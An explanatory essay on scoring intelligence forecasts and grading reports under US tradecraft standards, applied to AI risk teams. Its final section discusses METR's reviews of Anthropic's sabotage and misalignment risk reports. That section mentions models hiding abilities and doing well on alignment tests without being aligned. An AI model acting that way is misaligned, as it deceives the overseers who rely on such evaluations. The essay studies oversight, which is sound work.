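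Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, used a larger set of 3,622 forecasts to test whether easy topics explained the analysts' good scores. The analysts had expressed these forecasts only in words, and the researchers were able to translate 2,013 of them into numbers. Those forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. If easy topics explained the results, the reports' headline judgments should have scored worse than the rest, and near-certain forecasts (5% or less, or 95% or more) should have discriminated best. The headline judgments did not score worse, and the near-certain forecasts discriminated less well than the less certain ones.

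These tests weaken the objection without removing it. An analyst's certainty shows only how easy a question seemed. A stronger test would be to give other forecasters the same questions and measure how much worse they did.

The other 1,609 forecasts, or 44%, were too vague to code. Even if each counted as a 50% forecast, the full set would still clearly beat various guessing strategies. But Mandel and Barnes concluded that the agency should stop using such vague language, since a forecast that researchers can't code probably doesn't help an official much either.

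*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this research. Analysts' forecasts were accurate but underconfident whether or not the analysts had attached numbers. However, a new analysis of the data showed that the forecasts became substantially less accurate when readers interpreted the verbal terms for themselves. The good scores therefore apply to the probabilities the analysts meant, and a minister who takes "likely" to mean something else gets a less accurate forecast than the one the researchers scored.

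### Scoring reports that contain only words

Intelligence reports often use phrases like "fair chance" or "could occur", which don't stand for a specific probability. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) described a way to score such reports anyway. Lehner and Michelson worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

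First, several reviewers read a report, and each writes down the probability it implies for a specific event. If their answers are close, the average fairly summarizes what the report told its readers. Widely scattered answers mean the report made no real forecast about that event. Then subject experts who have seen neither the forecast nor the inferred probabilities judge whether the event happened.

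For example, a 2007 US intelligence estimate said that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Five reviewers inferred probabilities between 70% and 85% that outsiders would not be a major driver, averaging 79%. The outcome was harder to settle, with one expert saying the forecast had definitely proved false and another unable to answer. Readers can evidently agree on the probability a forecast implies without being sure what would prove it wrong.

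Lehner and colleagues applied the method to ten documents: two declassified US estimates and eight reports from the commercial publishers Jane's and Stratfor. The experts could judge 144 events. Of the 34 events with an inferred probability of about 80%, 28 happened, as did seven of the 15 at about 60%. The inferred probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about ten percentage points. The forecasts were slightly overconfident, whereas the Canadian ones had been underconfident. The researchers had hypothesized that analysts persistently overestimate their accuracy, but they reported that their data didn't fit this hypothesis.

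A grader could use the same method on AI developers' reports, but for rare disasters should measure disagreement between readers as a ratio. Anthropic once called a catastrophic risk from its models "very low, but not fully negligible". Suppose five readers gave that phrase probabilities ranging from 0.1% to 5%. Their estimates would be within five percentage points of one another, which counts as close agreement for ordinary political forecasts, but the highest would be fifty times the lowest.

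### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner later used the method to compare written reports directly with a prediction market, in which participants buy and sell shares in possible events and the price serves as the group's probability. US intelligence agencies ran such a market, with play money, on a classified network. The researchers turned passages from 41 well-regarded reports from 2012 to 2014 into 99 questions and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts who hadn't written the reports read them and inferred probabilities for the same questions.

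The market's probabilities were on average 30 percentage points from the outcome (counted as 0% or 100%), and the probabilities readers inferred from the reports were 42 points away. The market had later information, because its questions were posted 13 to 237 days after a report came out. But its lead was no larger after long delays than after short ones, and it kept most of that lead when the readers updated their inferences with recent news. Stastny and Lehner attributed the market's lead to the wisdom of crowds.

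Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate...*, reanalysed their data and disagreed. Before opening each report, the five analysts who read them had each made their own forecast on the question, working alone. Those forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188. The analysts did worse, scoring 0.252, only when they had to infer the probability implied by someone else's report.

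Mandel also argued that the readers had mixed their own views into their inferences. The probabilities they inferred from the reports had a correlation of 0.52 with their own estimates. Across the five readers, accuracy on one set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the other, and the worst reader's average Brier score was two and a half times the best reader's. With different readers, the reports might have seemed much more or less accurate.

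Stastny and Lehner replied that some correlation is inevitable because both sets of forecasts are about the same events. Someone who guesses next year's monthly temperatures and then copies a published forecast will produce two similar lists, even if the copying is unbiased. To separate this effect from bias, they compared each reader's inferences with other readers' personal forecasts. The correlation averaged 0.43 when the inferences and forecasts came from the same reader and 0.26 when they came from different readers. From this they estimated that bias explained about 12% of the variation. They added that they had set out to measure how readers understood the reports, regardless of what the authors meant.

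That reply answers the charge of bias fairly well but barely addresses the readers' unaided forecasts, which remain the best reason to doubt that the crowd explains the difference in accuracy. Market participants also chose their questions and got regular feedback on their accuracy, unlike the analysts who wrote the reports. Mandel proposed a cleaner trial in which market participants and analysts using conventional methods would answer identical questions from the start.

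The contest is probably better evidence of how badly the reports communicated. For 83 questions, at least two readers inferred a probability from the reports, and on 22 of those questions their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. By the test that Lehner and colleagues had proposed in 2010, the reports made no real forecast on those 22 questions, even though the reports were among the agencies' best work. The forecasts that readers did find were often too high. Readers inferred a probability of roughly 70% for 24 events, and eight of those happened. The market's forecasts had the same fault to a lesser degree.

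### The ACE tournament

The best-known claim in this field is that amateur superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. It comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), a four-year tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Five academic and industry teams competed to produce the most accurate geopolitical forecasts, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won.

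In the tournament's third year, the agency compared the project's forecasts with the classified prediction market on 139 shared questions. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They add that the forecasts came from a mixture of ordinary participants and superforecasters, and that there are no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Because the company has an obvious interest in claiming that superforecasters beat analysts, this caveat deserves some weight.

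The winning method selected forecasters, gave more weight to those with better records and suitable test results, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research, found that a prediction market of the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market, but that a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Much of the winning method's lead over the analysts may therefore come from how it combined forecasts, and the analysts might have closed the gap if someone had combined theirs in the same way.

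A remark by Tetlock in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* fits this reading. He says that the project beat the classified market by 25 or 30 percent, and that superforecasters beat the project's own market by about the same margin. If so, the two markets were about equally accurate, even though forecasters in one of them had access to classified information.

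The review by technicalities and colleagues raises two smaller problems. The agency's researchers picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it. The tournament's scoring rule also rewarded inflated probabilities on questions that could close early, a flaw Sempere and Lawsen described. The project's survey forecasters were competing under that rule, unlike the analysts in the market, so it may have favoured the project.

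The columnist David Ignatius published the 30% figure in the Washington Post in November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know what data Ignatius had seen.

The comparison supports only a fairly narrow conclusion, that a well-designed way of combining public forecasts beat one classified market over one year of questions. Nobody knows how many of the analysts in that market were experts on the questions they answered, so an Africa specialist could have been betting on the price of the rouble. The comparison also didn't test the agencies' written reports, which are what officials read.

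### Whether agencies should keep score

When Lehner and colleagues suggested measuring accuracy, analysts typically objected strongly. Most preferred to have experienced people review important reports and draw lessons from them. The researchers answered that experts are bad judges of their own record. In one study they cite, doctors who were 80% sure of a pneumonia diagnosis were right about 18% of the time. In another, political analysts remembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what happened than they had actually been.

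Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, recommend grading many forecasts together. They accept the common objection that, on any single forecast, good analysis can turn out wrong and bad analysis can turn out right. Over many forecasts this matters less, just as a poker player who misjudges the odds may win a hand but will lose over a season. Lehner and colleagues would still review individual failures for ideas about what went wrong, but would test those ideas against the larger record before changing how analysts work.

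Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that agencies have good reason to find out whose judgment is reliable, because they rely on judgment when questions are new. Some analysts object that intelligence questions are unique, so an average over them is meaningless. But if the same question kept recurring, an agency could estimate the probability from past results and would hardly need analysts.

A harder problem is that some questions are more difficult than others. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest comparing analysts only with others who work on similar topics, much as a hospital wouldn't compare the survival rates of heart surgeons' patients with those of orthopaedists' patients. They also suggest that independent raters could label questions in advance as more or less predictable. Tetlock and Mellers agree that the rating should come first, but they warn that it asks people to predict unpredictability.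 If the question is whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash by a certain date, and they don't, the question may have been easy, or a nervous junior officer may have nearly set off a clash that would have been very hard to predict. People may still not know which was true, even decades later.

Warnings are also hard to score because a government that acts on one may prevent the event. Lehner and colleagues suggest measuring this effect by sorting forecasts by whether they influenced policy and comparing the accuracy of each group. They saw no sign of the effect in their own data, but that is weak evidence because eight of their ten documents came from commercial publishers whose reports were less likely to influence governments. They add that an early warning usually concerns an improbable event. A team that gives many such events a 10% chance is doing well if about nine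 in ten never happen.

The Brier score treats too high and too low a probability as equally bad, but Tetlock and Mellers concede that officials do not. Other advocates of scoring largely pass over this problem. An analyst whose only error was missing the start of a world war is unlikely to get much praise. Giving priority questions more weight, as Friedman and Zeckhauser propose, would help somewhat, but someone would have to set the priorities beforehand.

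The workload is the weakest objection to scoring forecasts. A US intelligence official estimated that grading nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean checking at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up by each grading one judgment a day, or five people if they worked only on weekdays.

Failing to score forecasts also causes problems. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe offices that reward analysts for the number of reports they write, and analysts whose careers suffer from one prominent mistake because nobody can point to the rest of their record. Tetlock and Mellers add that agencies blamed for missing an attack tend to issue more warnings afterward, and those blamed for a false alarm tend to issue fewer. Neither response makes the agency better at telling real threats from false ones, and without scores the lack of improvement is hard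 to notice.

Friedman and Zeckhauser, and Tetlock and Mellers, seem to have the stronger case, at least for forecasts that resolve within a few years. Most agencies have not followed their advice, and Mandel and Irwin found in 2021 that most intelligence organisations still did not track their accuracy. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), proposes a compromise in which forecasting methods are fitted to the structured techniques that analysts already use.

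### What carries over to AI risk teams

An AI risk team could adopt the Canadian procedure almost unchanged by assigning numbers to its probability phrases, logging every forecast and asking outsiders to judge the outcomes. This would also ease the shortage of data, since the Canadian researchers got roughly 220 scored forecasts a year by taking every forecast from every report. Forecasts from the same page often share a cause, so they provide less information than the same number of independent forecasts. Even so, a team would learn something about its calibration within a year or two.

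The accuracy of the Canadian analysts is much less likely to carry over to AI risk assessment. Almost all of their forecasts looked less than a year ahead. Forecasts of more than six months were about as accurate as shorter ones, but that doesn't show that forecasts about 2035 would be. The analysts were also forecasting the behaviour of governments and armed groups, which have long histories to learn from. Senior analysts did better, perhaps because they had seen similar situations before. Nobody has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe, so it is unclear what experience would help AI risk teams in the same way.

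The share of claims that nobody could score may be the most useful warning. In the first Canadian study, about a third of the unconditional forecasts lacked a number or had no clear outcome. In the second, 44% were too vague to code. AI risk reports that rate dangers as "low" or "moderate" would probably do worse. A grader can work out this share on the day a report appears, and a team can lower it by writing more clearly. It would be a bad target on its own, because a team could also lower it by adding dozens of trivial forecasts about next month's benchmarks.

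Some claims would not fit the scoring procedure, however clearly the team wrote them. If the example unit had worked in Barnes's division, its 70% for judgment A would have become 75%, and the outside experts could have determined the outcome the following January. Judgment C would have been excluded at the first step because it was a conditional forecast. The two lowest values on the scale were 0% and 10%, so the unit's 3% for judgment B and its rival's 0.1% would both have been rounded to zero, and the record would have shown no difference between them.

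## How intelligence reports are graded on their method

The example unit puts the yearly chance of an AI-caused disaster at 3%, and its rival puts it at 0.1%. Decades may pass before events show which figure is more accurate, but a reviewer can examine how each unit reached its estimate as soon as the reports come out. US intelligence agencies have had written rules for this kind of review since 2007. The rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, include nine tradecraft standards for how analysts should source, argue and word an assessment.

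### From the Iraq estimate to Directive 203

The directive grew out of two failures. The agencies did not foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in October 2002 they badly misjudged Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal assessment on behalf of all the agencies. Several inquiries put most of the blame on the agencies. In 2004 Congress passed a reform act that called for standards of analysis and for an ombudsman to check reports against them. The first version of the directive followed in June 2007.

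*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, describes one episode behind the Iraq estimate. An informant code-named Curve Ball was arguably the most important source for the claim that Iraq could make biological weapons in mobile facilities. The only American intelligence official who had met Curve Ball told the CIA of doubts about the informant's credibility. The deputy head of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said", but added that somebody was owed a sentence or two of warning.

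Critics of the directive blame this failure on officials and agency politics, and say better rules for analysts wouldn't have prevented it. They build on the political scientist Richard Betts, who argued in 1978 that decision-makers cause most intelligence failures and that better analytic procedures can bring only marginal gains. A rule about describing sources might still have helped, because analysts who followed it would have told readers of the estimate about the doubts. But a rater who saw only the finished estimate could not have marked it down for omitting a warning the rater didn't know about.

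### What a rater looks for

Under the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), every report must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.) It must also meet the nine tradecraft standards:

| Standard | What a rater looks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources and methods | Where the information came from, how old it is, and whether the source might be biased or deceptive |
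| 2. Uncertainty | How likely each main judgment is, how confident the analyst is in its basis, and what causes the doubt |
| 3. Assumptions | A clear line between what sources reported, what the analyst assumed and what the analyst concluded |
| 4. Alternatives | Other plausible explanations or futures, and signs that would make them more likely |
| 5. Relevance | What the findings mean for the people who will read the report |
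| 6. Argument | A main message up front, coherent reasoning, and an account of contrary evidence |
| 7. Change | Whether the judgment differs from earlier ones, and why |
| 8. Accuracy | Clear, precise judgments about what will happen and when, including the difficult ones |
| 9. Visuals | Charts, maps or tables where they work better than text |

The second standard requires analysts to express likelihood using fixed terms for seven bands, from "remote" (1–5%) through "likely" (55–80%) to "nearly certain" (95–99%). The unit's 70% for judgment A would become "likely", and its 3% for judgment B would become "remote". The directive has no term for the rival's 0.1%, which is below the lowest band.

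Under the eighth standard, ODNI asks analysts for the most accurate judgments possible with the information available, and tells them not to avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. A rater usually can't know whether a new forecast is right, so in practice the rater marks the judgments as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". A clear prediction with no conditions can therefore earn the top mark and turn out false. Judgment C, which depends on whether the government adopts a security rule, would probably count as "conditioned" and earn a lower mark.

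### How agencies run the reviews

Each agency must run its own review programme, with the standards as the core criteria, and report on it to ODNI every year. ODNI also reviews reports from across the agencies, choosing subjects or regions to examine each year. It sends its findings to Congress and picks exemplary reports for training. Analysts who suspect bias or political pressure can complain in confidence to an ombudsman, although those outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first.

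Raters use a separate rating scale. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, an appeal for help with research on the subject, calls it the "industry standard" in US intelligence. ODNI has apparently not published the scale, but a research group that includes van Gelder has tested it. Van Gelder, who considered possible replacements in *What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale be like* (2019), says it runs to 26 pages and defines four grades for most standards: poor (0), fair (1), good (2) and excellent (3). Two raters assess a report and agree on its grades, and a third checks the result. The raters also write comments to explain each grade.

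The nine standards have not changed since 2015. ODNI has made two technical amendments, first to make the ombudsman more independent and later to require annual training for analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still showed the January 2015 directive in July 2026.

*Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, supports the standards but argues that they need updating for analysts who work with AI. Analysts would have to describe the data that went into an AI tool, keep a record of their prompts and explain why they chose their model. An AI risk team that uses AI models to write or check its assessments needs to document the same things.

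### How far raters agree

Marcoci and colleagues point out that grading reports this way makes sense only if raters apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. When the researchers began, nobody had published a proper test of any of these assumptions.

The raters in the first experiment were 41 postgraduate students in London who were familiar with marking schemes but not with intelligence work. They graded 27 reports, with three raters for each. The reports were answers to invented intelligence problems that contained all the information needed to solve them. Raters had about half an hour to read the scale and ask questions.

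The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between reports rather than between raters. The correlation for the students was 0.29. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and anything higher is excellent.

In a second experiment, 36 new students first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on how to grade a practice report. Agreement rose to 0.61 on the ten reports that had three raters. Marcoci and colleagues credit the training, but their design probably exaggerated its effect. They reused the reports that had produced the most disagreement in the first experiment, and some of that disagreement would have faded in any second round. Members of each practice group also graded the same report, so if one group settled on lenient marking,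 all the grades for its report rose together, which increased the measured agreement. With only ten reports, the margin of error ran from below zero to 0.89.

A larger test in Melbourne avoided both problems, because all 15 raters graded all 64 reports. The raters had research training in the humanities and experience of marking essays. They practised together for two hours, then worked alone under supervision over four days. Agreement was poor for a single rater and improved as the researchers averaged the grades of more raters:

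| Raters averaged | Agreement | Chance of ranking two reports correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 (poor) | 71% |
| 2 | 0.50 (fair) | 75% |
| 3 | 0.61 (good) | 78% |
| 6 | 0.77 (excellent) | 84% |
| 15 | 0.90 (excellent) | 90% |

The last column converts the agreement figure, r, into the chance that the raters put two randomly chosen reports in the same order as an unlimited panel of similar raters would. If grades follow a bell curve, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π. Guessing would give 50%, so a single rater's ranking is better than chance but often wrong.

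The researchers advise agencies to use at least three raters. They also found that dropping the standard on visuals raised agreement among three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters.

Official raters might do better than these volunteers because they have more practice and discuss their grades. But their task is harder, since real reports are longer and more complicated than answers to self-contained puzzles. Van Gelder says outsiders don't know how reliable the scale is inside the agencies.

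Two graders can agree closely if they prepare enough. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) graded 15 reports in two practice rounds and refined their instructions after each. On ten new reports, they reached 0.84 on a similar measure of agreement. This doesn't show that two pairs of graders would agree with each other, because another pair could practise as much and settle on a different reading of the standards.

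One reviewer's verdict on an AI risk report is therefore weak evidence of the report's quality. That applies to the "strong grade" that a reviewer in The National Interest gave part of the 2026 US threat assessment. To compare the example unit with its rival, a government would need several raters who each grade both units' reports.

### Whether good grades mean good reasoning

Even if raters agreed perfectly, they could be grading something other than the quality of the reasoning. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence* calls an analysis well reasoned if its arguments establish its conclusion. By that definition, the standards on relevance and visuals have little to do with reasoning, even if they help busy officials.

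Marcoci and colleagues tested the second assumption by comparing the students' grades with quality ratings by people experienced in assessing arguments. The correlation was 0.29 for students without training and 0.61 for students with it, so the trained students' grades accounted for a little over a third of the variation in the experts' ratings. The experts were members of the research project who had spent a long time discussing the problems. The study had to assume that they were good judges, and different experts might have rated the reports differently.

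The Melbourne raters felt that they were ticking boxes, because a report could earn marks for putting facts and assumptions under separate headings even when it separated them badly. One rater described a report that didn't address the question but scored highly because it had a clear message. Raters also felt forced to penalise effort, because an analyst who gave a probability with no explanation got a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake could do worse.

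Van Gelder thinks the scale reflects decades of experience but sees problems in how it divides the subject. The first standard covers sources, data and methods, so a report that describes its sources carefully but never mentions its method is hard to grade. The standards on argument and alternatives overlap, because an argument for the best explanation has to consider other explanations.

Adding the grades into a total makes the problem worse. Eight of the standards have a top mark of 3, which gives a maximum of 24. A report with a zero for logic and top marks for everything else would score 21, while a report that was good in every respect would score only 16. Multiplying the grades would prevent this, but then a report with no charts could score zero. Van Gelder thinks it is more promising to set minimum grades, so that no report could be excellent overall without excellent logic. Someone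 would still have to choose the minimums. In Marcoci and colleagues' first experiment, a version of this method reduced agreement between raters from 0.29 to zero.

Grading also takes a lot of effort. To judge whether a report has considered the right alternatives, a rater has to work out what they are, which can be as hard as writing the report. Van Gelder suggests that experts could start from full marks and deduct points for the faults they find. On judgment B, an expert would probably go straight to the source of the 3%. The scale makes the expert work through every standard, yet van Gelder thinks its 26 pages may still give a beginner too little help.

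### Whether better method brings better forecasts

The third assumption is the most important and has the least evidence behind it. Tetlock and Mellers, whom Marcoci and colleagues quote, called the agencies' reliance on it a "massive institutional bet". The intelligence historian Richard Immerman mentioned a few studies that seemed to link outstanding tradecraft with accuracy, but Marcoci and colleagues had no access to them.

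Manger and van der Weide tested the link with reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces. During a four-week course, the trainees wrote 3,000-word reports on real security questions using only public sources. The researchers started with 248 reports, written between 2018 and 2024, and could use 105. Most of the rest described a situation but contained no predictions.

They graded each report on seven of the nine standards, for a maximum of 21 points. They left out the standards on visuals and on changes from earlier reports, which didn't apply. They adapted the accuracy standard so that a report earned marks for describing the key factors behind an event rather than for being right about it. To score the forecasts, they turned each verbal probability into a number and searched a news database to see whether each predicted event had happened.

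The average method grade was only 8.2 out of 21. Reports with higher grades tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation was weak to moderate (−0.36, negative because a lower Brier score is better) and left most of the differences in accuracy unexplained.

The link looked stronger when the researchers counted only whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50%. If someone picked one successful report and one failed report at random, the successful one would have the higher method grade about three times in four. But roughly a quarter of the successful reports had poor method grades.

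The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that following the standards made anyone more accurate. More able trainees may both write better reports and make better forecasts. The researchers also graded many of the reports years after the trainees wrote them, and knowing how events turned out could have influenced the grades. The trainees were not especially good forecasters either. Their average Brier score was 0.185, compared with 0.074 for the experienced Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied.

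Only three standards seem to account for the link with Brier scores: explaining uncertainty, arguing clearly and describing the key factors. Grades for sourcing, separating facts from assumptions, considering alternatives and relevance had no significant relationship with accuracy. The researchers suggest that the sourcing grade measured how well trainees described their sources, which may have little to do with how good the sources were. The relevance grade may have meant little because the trainees were writing for fictional customers. Dropping any standard on the evidence of 105 reports would be rash, but there is even less reason to assume that all of them matter equally.

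A link this weak could still be useful when there is almost no other evidence. Nobody has tested whether the three-in-four figure applies to AI risk, but suppose it does, and raters gave the example unit a higher method grade than its rival. If exactly one of the two is right about judgment B and both seemed equally credible beforehand, the odds would move from even to 3 to 1 in favour of the example unit. About 37 years without a disaster would move the odds equally far the other way.

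However, the two units might easily get the same grade. Each could describe its sources, explain its uncertainty and discuss the other's estimate, and their estimates could still differ by a factor of thirty. Method grading would help more if it exposed a serious fault in one of the reports. For example, the rival's 0.1% might depend on an unstated assumption that every developer's safeguards will work.

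### Competing hypotheses and other structured techniques

The directive also tells analysts to use techniques that reveal and reduce bias. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the plausible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is supposed to stop analysts from collecting support for their first idea.

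Agencies have recommended such techniques despite little experimental evidence that they work. Marcoci and colleagues cite Stephen Coulthart's review of the 12 techniques in an official US handbook. Coulthart found that researchers had studied only six of them, three had credible studies behind them, and one had consistently worked in experiments.

Welton Chang and colleagues, whom Marcoci and colleagues also cite, doubt the theory behind the techniques too. A method that reduces one bias may produce the opposite one, so that overconfident analysts become underconfident. That would make matters worse for analysts like the Canadians, who were already underconfident. Breaking a judgment into many smaller ones also creates more chances for error. An analyst who checks ten pieces of evidence against five explanations makes fifty small judgments, and a few bad ones could change the answer.

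The Dutch trainees had learned several structured techniques and had to develop competing hypotheses, yet many of their reports dealt poorly with alternatives. The reports that handled alternatives better were not noticeably more accurate. Manger and van der Weide suggest that considering alternatives may not help an analyst choose the right probability. But the grades covered only what appeared in the reports, so they can't show whether using the techniques well would have helped a trainee.

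The Cipher Brief's writer is more hopeful, because AI tools can now test many hypotheses against large amounts of evidence, which used to take analysts a lot of time. That would make the techniques easier to use, but agencies would still need to find out whether they improve accuracy.

### Holding forecasters to account for method or results

How managers use grades may matter as much as the grades themselves. The Dutch trainees had to answer for their method but not their results, and Manger and van der Weide think this may have made them less accurate. They cite a study by Chang and colleagues, which found that forecasters who had to account for their work were more accurate than those who did not. Forecasters who answered for their results adapted better than those who answered for their method, and their advantage grew over time.

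The advantage may have grown because people who answer for results have a strong reason to learn from each one. An AI risk team could hold its analysts accountable for the results of claims like judgment A, which resolves within a year. For judgment B, nobody in the unit is likely to get useful feedback during their career, so managers can hold analysts accountable for little except their method.

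### Compliance and caution

Analysts who know which features raters will check for have an incentive to include them, whether or not they improve the analysis. The Cipher Brief's writer, who wants to keep the standards, warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". The writer adds that usefulness to decision-makers is only fifth among the nine standards, so some analysts may conclude it isn't a priority.

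Grading may also make analysts more cautious. If they lose more marks for a faulty explanation than for none, they are safer saying less. This is a particular concern for AI risk teams, because their important claims rest on thin evidence and any explanation of a figure like 3% will be easy to criticise.

The directive's defenders can cite its instruction not to avoid difficult judgments, and the Dutch study gives them some support. About a quarter of the trainees' forecasts were 50–50, the most cautious answer, and only 28% of those events happened. If the trainees had been reporting real uncertainty, about half should have happened. Reports with 50–50 forecasts got lower method grades than successful reports, so the raters were not rewarding noncommittal forecasts.

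In the first London experiment, educated people who read the same standards disagreed widely about whether a report met them. This suggests that the standards were not easy to apply. They should have been easy if, as some critics argue, they are common sense and analysts followed most of them long before 2004.

A deeper objection is that good analysis depends on insight, which no checklist can capture. John Gentry, one of the directive's main critics, accepts that the standards have helped new and weak analysts but thinks they offer little to experienced ones. Marcoci and colleagues reply that critics ask too much of the reform. Betts had said only marginal improvements were possible, and Marcoci and colleagues argue that the directive has delivered at least that. Their experiments support this claim for the grading of reports but did not test whether forecasts improved.

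Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the development of the standards, said in 2008 that data on thousands of reports showed the agencies were improving. Agencies that train analysts to meet a set of standards and then grade them on those standards should expect grades to rise, even if their forecasts are no more accurate. A stronger test would compare the grades with a record of how forecasts turned out, which analysts have long resisted keeping.

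### When officials dispute a report's method

Method grades can also be used to attack opponents in a political dispute. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports for failing to meet tradecraft standards and to stay independent of politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them from hundreds. The agency released three of them, on women's role in white extremist violence, access to contraception in the COVID-19 pandemic, and LGBT activists in the Middle East. *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (Lyngaas, 2026) traced the three to the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations.

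In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile reached the opposite verdict on the report on women and extremism, arguing that its analysis was strong and that officials withdrew it to serve the administration's political agenda. Both sides were judging method, so waiting for an outcome wouldn't settle their disagreement. The experiments suggest that two honest reviewers could disagree this much, but officials who dislike a report's conclusion also have a motive to find fault with its method.

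Ratcliffe had also released an internal review of how the agencies produced their 2016 assessment of Russian interference in the US election. CIA reviewers criticised the rushed timeline, uneven access to secret information and too much involvement by agency heads. Those are good reasons to re-examine the assessment, but they don't show that its conclusions were wrong.

An AI risk team that reports an unwelcome probability, such as 3%, could face similar accusations from a government or an AI developer. A panel of at least three raters would make those accusations easier to judge, if the officials who receive the report don't choose the raters. The panel could also grade the reports without knowing which unit wrote them or what probability each gave.

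## How outsiders review AI developers' risk reports

People who grade intelligence reports usually see only the finished text. Outsiders who review an AI developer's risk report sometimes also see internal test results, earlier drafts and unpublished models, and some run their own tests. This lets them check the evidence as well as the argument. However, the developer usually decides what reviewers can see and often has a say in what they publish.

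### What a developer asserts

In a risk report, a developer estimates how likely its AI systems are to cause catastrophic harm and explains its reasoning. A safety case is a narrower, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's report of August 2026 combines the two. Its section on misalignment sets out eight claims and a list of limitations before giving an overall rating. The first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but the first limitation is that those abilities might be stronger than the company believes.

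A reviewer with access can check test results today by rerunning a test or reading the records. Reviewers can also check how the developer reasons from results to risk. For example, if a model fails a set of research tasks, a reviewer can ask whether the tasks were realistic and whether a model that failed them could still do harm. Reviewers can also judge whether the developer admits as much uncertainty as its evidence warrants.

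One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that it has considered the routes to catastrophe that matter. A reviewer could refute this by naming a missing route but could never confirm it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, calls it odd that the company left cyberattacks out of its core threats.

Test results also don't measure risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a model's abilities are a source of danger, so ability scores should be one input to a risk estimate. Safety cases don't fill the gap, because they don't aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm is. A reviewer could accept all of a safety case and still have no number to compare with the 3% in judgment B.

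Cotra works at METR, the non-profit that has reviewed most of Anthropic's reports. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Good scores on alignment tests, for example, may show only that training taught a model to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish their evidence than check a company's claims one by one.

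### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's first review of this kind was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR agreed that the risk was very low. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

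METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in its risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about the use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. A small sample can be a serious problem by itself. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do their job, and all 20 say no. If 14% of the whole staff would have said yes, there would still be about a 5% chance of that result (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Surveying the whole staff would avoid this problem, but it would still measure only what employees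 think of the model.

METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". It saw a gap in Anthropic's argument too, which concentrated on full automation. AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it replaced the researchers, and that could also contribute to a catastrophe.

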